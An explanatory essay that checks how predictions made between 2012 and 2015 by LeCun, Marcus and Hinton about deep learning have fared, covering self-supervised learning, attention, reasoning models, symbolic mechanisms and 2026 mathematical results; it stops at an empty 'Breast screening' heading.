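# How the 2012–2015 predictions about deep learning and general AI have fared

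## Deep learning in 2012–2015 and what LeCun said it still lacked

Deep learning builds software from artificial neural networks with many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. In an image network, the first list holds the pixel values. Early layers come to respond to edges, later ones to parts of objects, and the last layer gives a score to each possible answer, such as "car" or "house". These detectors arise from the weights, the adjustable numbers in the sums, rather than being written by hand. A large network in 2015 had hundreds of millions of weights.

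Supervised learning sets a network's weights using examples that people have labelled with the right answer. In *Deep Learning*, a 2015 review in the journal *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, three pioneers of the field, describe the usual procedure. Researchers show the network a few images and measure how far its scores are from the right ones. They calculate whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this until the average error stops falling, then test the network on images not used in training.

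The procedure dates from the 1980s, and by the late 1990s most researchers had given up on it. The ImageNet competition of 2012 changed their minds. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about a million labelled pictures, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto came first with an error of 15.3%, or 16.4% without the extra training pictures they used. The runner-up, a Tokyo team working with hand-designed image features, had 26.2% (ImageNet, 2012). The best error had been 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, according to the organisers' slides (ImageNet, 2012), so the older methods made no progress in 2012, while the new one cut the error by about ten points. The winning network had 60 million weights and trained for about a week on two graphics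 processors.

That jump set off a run of claims about what deep learning could not do, what it would need next, and when machines would match people. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Geoffrey Hinton, Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber all made claims definite enough to check. Checking one requires its exact wording, its date, its deadline if it has one, and something observable that would have turned out differently if the claim were false. Each claim is then scored as right, partly right, wrong, not yet due, or too vague to score. Many famous remarks are too vague to score. In Piatetsky's *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (2014), for example, LeCun compared AI research to speeding down a highway in fog with a brick wall at the far end, but he said only that deep learning "may" hit the wall as earlier methods had, which no outcome could disprove.

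### LeCun's list

LeCun criticised deep learning as an insider. At Bell Labs he had built networks that read handwritten cheques, and in 2015 he ran AI research at Facebook. In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning?* (LeCun, 2015), the abstract of a talk to a computer-vision conference that June, he named three things that deep learning systems lacked "as they exist today".

LeCun said deep learning systems still lacked "mechanisms for reasoning, search, and inference". He said they also lacked short-term memory to hold isolated facts while answering a question or following a video, and the ability to learn without human labels (unsupervised learning), as animals and people mostly do.

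This was an accurate description of deep learning in 2015, and LeCun's critics would have agreed with it. The part that can be scored is his view of what fixing these shortcomings would take. For complex reasoning, he said "new concepts are needed". Several groups had proposed add-on memory modules, but he said "new ideas are needed" there too. He was firmest on vision, where he had "little doubt" that progress "will require breakthroughs in unsupervised learning, particularly for video understanding".

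The Nature review had appeared a month earlier, and its last page contains more forecasts. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) expected unsupervised learning "to become far more important in the longer term". They expected deep learning to have a large impact on language "over the next few years", and systems that read documents to improve once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. They guessed that much of the progress in vision would come from networks that learn where to look. Ultimately, they expected major progress in AI to come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning.

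### Learning without labels

In early 2015, LeCun conceded in an interview with *Spectrum* that unsupervised techniques worked but that anyone could beat them by collecting more labelled data. Industry's applications were therefore all supervised, but he said "it won't be that way in the future."

It wasn't, and the method that broke through was already in the Nature review, in a passage on word vectors. Take a text, hide the next word, and train the network to predict it from the words before. The text supplies its own answers, so no one has to label anything. This is self-supervised learning, the form of unsupervised learning that succeeded. A language model is a network trained this way on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity that training reduces is

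L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave that token a probability of one half, the token adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. Grammar lowers the loss a little. So does knowing that Oslo is in Norway, or how a proof usually continues, and the one objective rewards all of it.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as the 2012 ImageNet winner. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Roughly three-fifths came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, books and Wikipedia. When its input included two or three examples of a task, GPT-3 could often complete the next one, though nobody had trained it on that task.

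GPT-3 was still awkward to use because it continued text, so it sometimes followed a question with more questions. OpenAI used human feedback to turn such a model into ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. First, people wrote model answers, and the network trained on them by ordinary supervised learning. Then people ranked several of the network's answers to the same prompt, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model generated answers, the second network scored them, and training adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The human labels were few compared with the hundreds of billions of unlabelled tokens, which supplied most of the model's knowledge. But the product that persuaded the public depended on those labels as well as on unsupervised learning.

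The Nature review's expectation was right, and so was the one about language, if about five years counts as "a few". LeCun went further in MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), predicting software agents that would understand our sentences and reply with answers, clarifying questions and suggestions. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the method that worked for pixels and sound would also work for language, but LeCun turned out to be closer to right.

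In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he had advocated self-supervised learning for years without expecting its main success to be in language. He had spent a decade trying to predict video.

### Short-term memory

A recurrent network, the standard tool for text in 2015, reads one word at a time and compresses everything it has read into a single list of numbers, so it loses older facts. LeCun's abstract listed LSTM, Memory Networks, Neural Turing Machines and Stack-Augmented RNNs as remedies. An LSTM adds cells that copy their value forward from step to step until a learned gate clears them. A Neural Turing Machine has a tape-like store that the network learns to read from and write to. A memory network, which LeCun's group at Facebook had invented, adds a bank of stored facts and looks up the relevant ones.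 After reading a 15-sentence summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, such a network could answer a question about where Frodo was.

Today's language models have no separate bank or tape. They use attention. From each token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. To process token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including i, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one:

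wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The output for token i is the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight wᵢⱼ. LeCun's test of common sense in 2015 was whether a computer could tell from the sentence "Yann picked up the bottle and walked out of the room" that the bottle left the room too. With attention, a model answering a later question about the bottle can use "picked up" and "walked out" directly, however many words come in between, because all the earlier words are still available to it.

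The network can use earlier text as long as it fits in the context window, the stretch of text the network can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, and by 2024 Google had a model with a window of a million. The network never has to learn what to store, which was the hard part of training a network to use a memory tape. But in the plain version, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, and the network can't use anything outside the window unless another program puts it back.

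Attention was not new in June 2015. Researchers in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory had published it for translation the year before, and the Nature review cites their paper. The transformer, introduced in 2017, dropped recurrence and stacked layers of attention. LeCun now describes it as a stack of "associative memory modules", nearly the same terms the Nature review used for memory networks. The design that prevailed was therefore closely related to one item on LeCun's list, but with the memory built in rather than attached. The abstract was right that the modules of 2015 would not be enough. The review's forecast that attention would improve recurrent networks was partly right, because attention ended up replacing them.

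### Reasoning and search

The first thing LeCun said deep learning lacked combined two problems that turned out to be separate. One was producing structured output, such as a long text or a labelled map of an image, which LeCun wrote would "require sophisticated search and inference algorithms" to satisfy many constraints at once. GPT-3 wrote long texts by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the input. By LeCun's own account in 2026, that process involves no search. The claim was wrong, at least for text, but the mistake was natural because hardly anyone in 2015 thought a procedure with no look-ahead would produce pages of fluent text.

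The other problem was reasoning itself. In August 2015 LeCun told MIT Technology Review that neural networks had shown only very simple reasoning and that no one had worked out how to teach them to plan. Plain language models reasoned better, but they were unreliable on problems with many steps. The remedy came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained further by trial and reward.

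DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a full recipe in January 2025. Start with a language model and a stock of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a numerical result or code with tests. For each problem, have the model write a group of attempts, working included. Give each attempt a reward r, which is high if the final answer is correct. Then compute how much better each attempt did than its group,

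Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

and shift the weights so that the tokens in attempts with positive A become more probable and those in attempts with negative A less so. No one shows the model how to reason. Habits that lead to correct answers, like checking a step or abandoning a bad line, spread because they get rewarded. In DeepSeek's first experiment the score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

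LeCun describes how current systems reason a little differently. In his account, the model produces many candidate sequences, a second network rates them, and the system keeps the best one. He calls this "a very primitive form" of search. Some systems do work this way, but a reasoning model can also search within a single sequence, trying an approach and going back when it fails. The discussion of Marcus's list covers how far this has taken these models in mathematics.

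The Nature review's forecast that major progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning was right. Its further claim, that new paradigms must replace the rule-based handling of symbols "by operations on large vectors", is too vague to score, because the network operates on vectors internally but produces its reasoning steps as sentences, which are clearly symbolic.

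### New ideas or bigger networks

Well before LeCun's talk, Hinton had offered a rival view. In Markoff's *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (2012), a New York Times report written weeks after the ImageNet result, he said that researchers only had to "keep making it bigger and faster" for the results to improve.

Most of the methods that filled the gaps already existed when the Nature review came out. Neural next-word prediction dates from around 2001 and attention from 2014. Reinforcement learning, the general name for learning by trial and reward, was already beating video games, and LeCun says the scheme of generating candidates and scoring them goes back to the 1960s. The transformer was a new invention, and the discovery that people's rankings could train a chatbot was a more modest advance. Everything else was scale, and without it none of these methods would have achieved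 much. A transformer with 60 million weights, for example, cannot hold a conversation.

That record supports Hinton's statement more than LeCun's, but it does not refute LeCun. Someone did have to invent the transformer, and a larger version of a 2015 recurrent network would still have had the washed-out memory he complained of. The claim that "new concepts are needed" for complex reasoning was partly right. The concepts were mostly old ones in a new combination, and the new discovery was that they worked at a size no one had tried.

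### Whether vision needed unsupervised learning

The vision claim was LeCun's most confident, and evidence against it appeared within months. A lecture from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, gives ImageNet error rates of 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.99% in 2016. A careful human's error rate is about 5.1%. The error nearly halved in the year of LeCun's talk. That gain came from deeper networks and human labels, without a breakthrough in unsupervised learning.

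Later results support LeCun more. People can't label everything a camera might see, and from about 2021 the strongest general-purpose vision networks learned from hundreds of millions of web images paired with their captions. People wrote those captions, but not as training labels, so they don't fit neatly as either labelled or unlabelled data. In 2025, Meta's DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images without captions, and its features did very well at outlining objects and judging depth. LeCun himself reports that self-supervised learning has turned out much harder for video than for text. "Will require" was too strong, so rating the prediction partly right is generous.

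The Nature review's prediction about vision has fared worse. The review expected much of the progress to come from systems that "combine ConvNets with RNNs that use reinforcement learning to decide where to look" (ConvNets are convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, and RNNs are recurrent networks). It was referring to work like that of Mnih, Heess and colleagues, whose 2014 network saved computation by moving a small high-resolution window around an image, as the eye does. The forecast was wrong, because the field instead processed whole images at once on faster chips. In 2025 OpenAI released reasoning models that crop and zoom into a picture while working on a question, a form of looking around learned partly through reinforcement learning, but without ConvNets or RNNs.

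Current models are also weakest at visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

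These questions were chosen partly because a failure on them would be startling, so the 73% doesn't measure how often models misread pictures in ordinary use. Other tests point the same way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to misperceiving what was in the image, 41% to missing what the image only implied, and 5% to faulty logic. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on things like counting and tracking, also reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. In 2015 LeCun listed vision as deep learning's success and reasoning as what it lacked, but nearly the reverse is true of these models.

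### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta and now chairs his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He is certain that machines will one day equal people in every domain, but he doubts that language models will achieve this and thinks that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" must come first.

The argument in LeCun and Manyika has three parts. First, predicting the next token works for text because the vocabulary is finite, so a network can give every candidate a probability. No one can do that for all possible next frames of a video, and most of the detail in them is unpredictable anyway. Second, a capable agent needs a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from the present state and a possible action, so that the agent can plan in situations it has never met. Third, companies improve language models with expert answers to common questions, but people also ask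 a great variety of uncommon ones, and on those a model that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

His alternative is called JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture. An encoder f turns the current observation x and the later observation y into shorter summaries, and a predictor g predicts the summary of y from the summary of x and an action a. Training reduces the distance between g(f(x), a) and f(y). Because g predicts a summary rather than the full observation, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flutter of individual leaves. An encoder that gave the same output for every input would make the distance easy to minimize, so much of the technical work goes into preventing that. To plan, the system searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

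Meta tested this in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it could steer a robot arm in a laboratory it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with success rates of 65% to 80%. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is still far from human-level ability.

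LeCun's criticism is aimed at "pure" language models, and the best reply to him starts there. He says that a pure model does no search, and that models which generate and select are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition the leading systems have not been pure for some time, yet they are still transformers that emit one token after another. If every successful addition removes a system from the class he criticizes, no system's success can count against his criticism. If the class instead includes language models plus whatever training people add to them, his claim that they must train on every situation they may meet looks weak. Kelly and colleagues open their paper with recent feats that include AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. That mathematics was new, so no training set can have contained it.

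LeCun's case is stronger on the physical world. The errors over mugs and neon signs are what one would expect if predicting words gives a weak grasp of space, although a poor image encoder would also produce them and might be much easier to fix. The drop from 96% or more to 85.8% on close variants also looks rather like the long tail he described. It is too early to judge his claim about the route to human-level AI. The claim would be wrong if a descendant of today's language models reached that level without anything like a JEPA inside it.

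## Marcus's 2012 list of what deep learning could not do

On 25 November 2012, days after the *New York Times* reported Hinton's call for bigger and faster networks, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied in the *New Yorker* that deep learning was "at best, only a small step toward the creation of truly intelligent machines". He listed what it was missing in a passage he quoted again in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). Deep learning techniques "lack ways of representing causal relationships", he wrote, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms. They were "likely to face challenges in acquiring abstract ideas like 'sibling' or 'identical to'". They had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences" and were "still a long way from integrating abstract knowledge", such as what objects are for. He added that the most powerful AI systems used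 deep learning as "just one element in a very complicated ensemble of techniques".

Most of the list is in the present tense, and it was a fair description of the networks of 2012. The winner of that year's ImageNet competition could only label photographs. It is less clear whether Marcus was also predicting that the gaps would last. "Likely to face challenges" refers to the future, but "no obvious ways" allows for a way that nobody had noticed yet. His later writing suggests that he did mean it as a forecast. In 2018 he repeated the list and added "I stand by that", and he wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning might be nearing a wall, "much as I anticipated earlier". The list is therefore worth testing both as a description of the networks of 2012 and as a forecast.

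### Diseases and symptoms

Language models have learned the link between diseases and symptoms, Marcus's own example, from text. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on 76 randomly chosen patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the doctors saw the same written records, and other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. By the time of admission to hospital, the model had reached 81.6%, against 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors. The study was small and the model did not have to examine anyone, but the results are hard to reconcile with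 the idea that a neural network cannot learn how diseases and symptoms are linked.

That tests the ability to recall known causes and reason backwards to them. Inferring an unknown cause from data is a different skill. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes both set off an alarm. Over many nights, burglaries and earthquakes are uncorrelated with each other, but each is correlated with the alarm. On the nights when the alarm rang, however, the two are negatively correlated, because ruling out a burglary makes an earthquake more likely. If no hidden factor is at work, this pattern fits only a causal structure in which burglaries and earthquakes both cause the alarm.

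Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built more than 200,000 problems of this kind. Each lists which variables are correlated, and under what conditions, and asks whether a causal claim follows. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 on a measure that rewards accepting valid claims and penalizes accepting invalid ones; random guessing scored about 20. Models trained on the problems scored about 95, but their scores fell sharply when the variables were renamed. Reasoning models do much better than conventional ones. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. When led through the inference in stages, these models scored nearly three times as high as conventional models.

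In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still write of an "inability of stochastic learners to understand causal relationships", though they concede in a footnote that adding a symbolic component does not by itself deal with causality either. The 2012 claim accurately described deep learning at the time, but as a forecast it was wrong about diseases and symptoms and partly right about inferring causes from data, which stayed difficult for another decade.

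### "Identical to"

Marcus's doubt about "identical to" went back to experiments he ran in the 1990s. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, such as 0010 in and 0010 out. A person who has seen these examples will copy 1111 as 1111, but the network tended to answer 1110. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the output unit for the last digit had never been trained to produce a 1. Each output unit has its own weights, so this one could not use what the others had learned about copying. The network had learned to copy each digit separately instead of learning the general rule f(x) = x, as a person does.

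In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants learn rules of this sort. The infants listened for two minutes to syllables in an ABA pattern ("ga ti ga") or an ABB pattern ("ga ti ti"). They then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the pattern they had not been trained on. Because the test syllables were new, the infants could not have been relying on particular syllables. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule over variables, and that the usual networks of the time could not learn such rules.

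Marcus never said that no network could handle variables. His *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) explains that a network might implement variables and rules using neurons or do without them, and that nearly all research had gone into the second kind. A network that nobody designed to handle variables might still learn to do so through training, which would be awkward for both sides.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for such mechanisms in Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta. They gave it two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random tokens, then a third with its last token missing. The model filled in the missing token correctly 95% of the time. The researchers then searched its attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side in each layer, and found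 three groups that work in sequence to complete the pattern.

For the prompt "cat rug cat, pen sky pen, dog cup", the answer is "dog". In the early layers, what the researchers call symbol abstraction heads compare each example's last word with the words before it. At the second "cat", they attend to the first "cat" but copy its position in the example, not the word. The result amounts to "same as the first item", which is the variable A. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the ends of the earlier examples, where the variable is A both times, and predict A again. In the later layers, retrieval heads retrieve the word that has the role of A in the current example and output "dog".

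The main evidence comes from transplanting activity between prompts. The researchers made pairs such as "cat rug cat" and "rug cat cat", which end in the same word but give it a different role. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced a head's output with its output from the other, and computed

s = (f(c\*)[y\*] − f(c\*)[y]) − (f(c)[y\*] − f(c)[y])

where f(c)[y] is the model's score for answer y to prompt c, c\* is the same prompt with the transplanted activity, y is the original answer and y\* is the answer that the other rule would give. A large s means that the head carries the role, since the word is the same in both. Only a few heads had a large s, and they sat in the layers and at the positions that the three-step account predicts.

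A program of a few lines would get 100% on this task, and ABA is about as simple as a rule over variables can be. But the result does not seem to be limited to one model. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (Smolensky, 2026) reports that in arithmetic, logic, code and language, an explicit formula for building symbolic structures can replace the process language models use to form their internal representations and leave their behaviour largely unchanged.

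In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems to find out where such mechanisms come from. They then swapped the average internal activity for role A with that for role B, which should flip a network's answer if it uses roles. The swap almost never flipped the answer after training on 200 different examples, but always did after 100,000. It also flipped only 5% of answers with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, compared with nearly all with 500 or more. The same mechanism appeared in multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention and are closely related to the networks Marcus had criticised.

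The even-number failure he described also appeared. When some tokens had always been A in training and others always B, networks with a small vocabulary learned those associations and failed when the roles were reversed. Marcus therefore seems to have been right that a system needs something like variables to grasp "identical to", but wrong to doubt that ordinary training could produce them. His argument about efficiency is stronger. The Nautilus essay says that multilayer perceptrons need large samples to approximate a universal rule, and 100,000 examples is a lot compared with the two minutes an infant needs. Once trained, however, Llama needs only two examples in its prompt.

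### "Sibling"

Finding someone's sibling takes two steps, from the person to a parent and from that parent to another child. Language models turned out to have trouble with the second step. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example. When given the parent and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time.

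The cause is next-word prediction. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but does not make his name more probable after hers. The researchers confirmed this by training models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave his name no higher probability than a random name. Yet models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. They have the concept of a parent or a sibling, but they cannot look up a stored fact in both directions, as a database can.

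Newer models still have this problem. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o lines from famous Chinese poems. It supplied the next line 82.7% of the time but the previous line only 34.3%. A model trained to fill in hidden words in any order had a much smaller gap, though it had learned fewer of the poems. A reasoning model can often work around the problem by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's mother, but this doesn't fix it. Marcus's "likely to face challenges" was partly right for both of his examples, because the challenges were real but models have overcome most of them.

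### Logical inference

The claim about logical inference has aged worst as a forecast. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and the hypothesis tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed.

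*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes Alpöge's release of about 17 million lines in the language Lean, without a paper to explain them. A proof in Lean is a kind of program, and a small piece of software called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. The kernel can only accept or reject steps, not suggest them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after checking that the formal statement matches the intended hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in the kernel. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

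But models have also failed at some remarkably simple tasks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew, even when the prompt included the method. Critics replied that ten discs take 1,023 moves, so the test partly measures whether a model will write out a long answer, and that the same models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of discs.

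In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, a 2026 post, Marcus points to a follow-up from Tufts University. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues compared neural networks for controlling robots with a hybrid that added a symbolic planner. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural model 34%. With four blocks, which neither kind had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. But these were robot controllers, not the models that prove theorems, and Marcus notes that the hybrid was purpose-built. The drop on close variants of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* is probably better evidence about leading models, even if much of the drop came from misread images.

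It seems that the leading models can carry out very long chains of inference but still cannot be trusted to get every short one right. That is a serious defect, but Marcus made a stronger claim in 2012, that such systems had no obvious way to do logical inference at all. He was right about the systems he was describing, though his claim was wrong as a forecast.

### What objects are for

PIQA, an English-language test introduced in 2019, consists of two-option questions about practical tasks, such as how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The correct option is to squeeze the bottle, put its mouth to the yolk and let go, so that suction lifts the yolk, rather than to keep pushing. People get about 95% of the questions right. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 116 language varieties, with questions by 335 researchers in 65 countries,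 many about local foods, tools and customs. In November 2025 Google reported *Global PIQA* scores of 93.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and between 90% and 92% for its rivals.

Random guessing would get half of these right, so the scores somewhat overstate what the models know. Chang and colleagues also found that accuracy differed by up to 37 points between languages and was lowest in those with the least text to learn from. A spoon has the same use in every language, so part of what the models know seems to be what people write about objects. Still, this is the knowledge Marcus named, "what they are for, and how they are typically used". Deep learning was a long way from it in 2012 and has since acquired most of it, at least in words. Seeing and handling the objects is harder, as LeCun's critique and the visual tests suggested.

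### One element in an ensemble

Marcus's example of a powerful ensemble in 2012 was Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The choice proved unlucky, and in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) he wrote that Watson, which IBM had once pitched as a revolution in medicine, was "more recently sold for parts". He now has better examples, and a popular one is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of folded proteins.

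AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence of amino acids. Conventional search software collects related sequences from other organisms and lines them up. Positions that tend to change together in evolution are probably in contact in the folded protein, since a change at one requires a matching change at the other. A network of 48 blocks then refines two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions. It updates the pairs in groups of three positions, because the distances from i to j and from j to k limit the distance from i to k. A final module treats each amino acid as a rigid piece and learns how to turn and shift the pieces into place. The network then feeds the result back through itself to improve it. At the 2020 round of CASP, a blind contest on newly measured proteins, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100. Its typical error along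 the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, about the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best entrant.

Belle and Marcus call AlphaFold 2 "very much in the spirit of" hybrid design, because people built geometry and biological knowledge into it. That stretches the word "hybrid," since the system's weights were all trained together and no component reasons by applying explicit rules to variables. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped much of the hand-built geometry, predicted atoms' coordinates more directly, and was more accurate.

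AlphaGeometry, also from DeepMind, is clearly a hybrid. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from a geometry problem, and if that doesn't solve it, a language model proposes an extra point or line. On 30 olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14 and the full system solved 25. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) took AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, as a sign that the field was moving toward neurosymbolic AI. But a year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad working in ordinary prose, without a proof checker.

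Opponents of hybrids have never accepted the general argument. According to Scientific American, LeCun calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks adding a hand-crafted symbolic part "is probably a mistake". Sutton bases this on what he calls the bitter lesson, which is that general AI methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten ones that build in human knowledge.

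Much of the dispute is about what counts as a hybrid approach. Belle and Marcus include the many language models that can now run Python code, though they acknowledge in a footnote that people disagree about whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. If it does, Marcus's claim is true of nearly every product on the market but tells us little, since any AI system runs alongside ordinary software. In 2018 he was more specific, expecting deep learning to handle much of perception, with symbol manipulation "playing a vital role in reasoning about abstract knowledge".

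The Riemann proof only partly supports Marcus's ensemble claim. Lean was vital because nobody could have trusted 17 million lines without it, and because a model can try again when a step is rejected. But Claude, with Alpöge's guidance, found the steps that Lean checked. The inventive part of the abstract reasoning therefore came from the neural network, which Marcus had expected to handle mainly perception. Symbolic tools do make the best systems more reliable, but they have not taken over abstract reasoning as he expected.

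### What Marcus says now

Two days after the proof's release, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant general AI had arrived. He argued that a gifted mathematician had steered the work for months, and that it depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that people had written over years and that has no equivalent in other fields. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was also astonishing but led to little else. He also criticized the proof's length, which he gave as 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge then admitted this figure was a joke and the real one was 60,000.

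The point about human guidance is fair for this proof, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It does not hold generally, since Torres notes that OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Deep Blue is also a poor comparison, because it could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model. Marcus's point about checking is stronger. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check whether a model's answer is correct, but no equivalent exists for medicine or business.

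Marcus has hedged. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he allowed that the system behind the October results might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or might be a clever use of Lean with no wider value. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he wrote that there are still "a zillion things" people usually manage and machines struggle with, beginning with not making things up. His description of deep learning as "a small step" toward truly intelligent machines is too vague to score, because he never said how far there was to go.

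## Hinton's forecast that AI would outdo radiologists

Marcus expected too little of deep learning, whereas Hinton expected too much in his best-known forecast. He made it in late 2016, just after the 2012–2015 period, at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. People "should stop training radiologists now", he said, as quoted by a radiology trainee in The New Republic. He said it was "just completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would "do better than radiologists", then allowed that it "might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down.

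According to the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, Hinton's reason was that deep learning could get far more experience than a radiologist. A radiologist sees only one career's worth of scans, while supervised learning can use the archives of many hospitals. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio shared the stage and that nobody objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time.

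Hinton predicted that AI would read medical images better than radiologists, that it would do so by 2021 or perhaps 2026, and that hospitals would need no new radiologists. The ten-year limit ran out in November 2026, so all three predictions can now be checked.

### Breast screening

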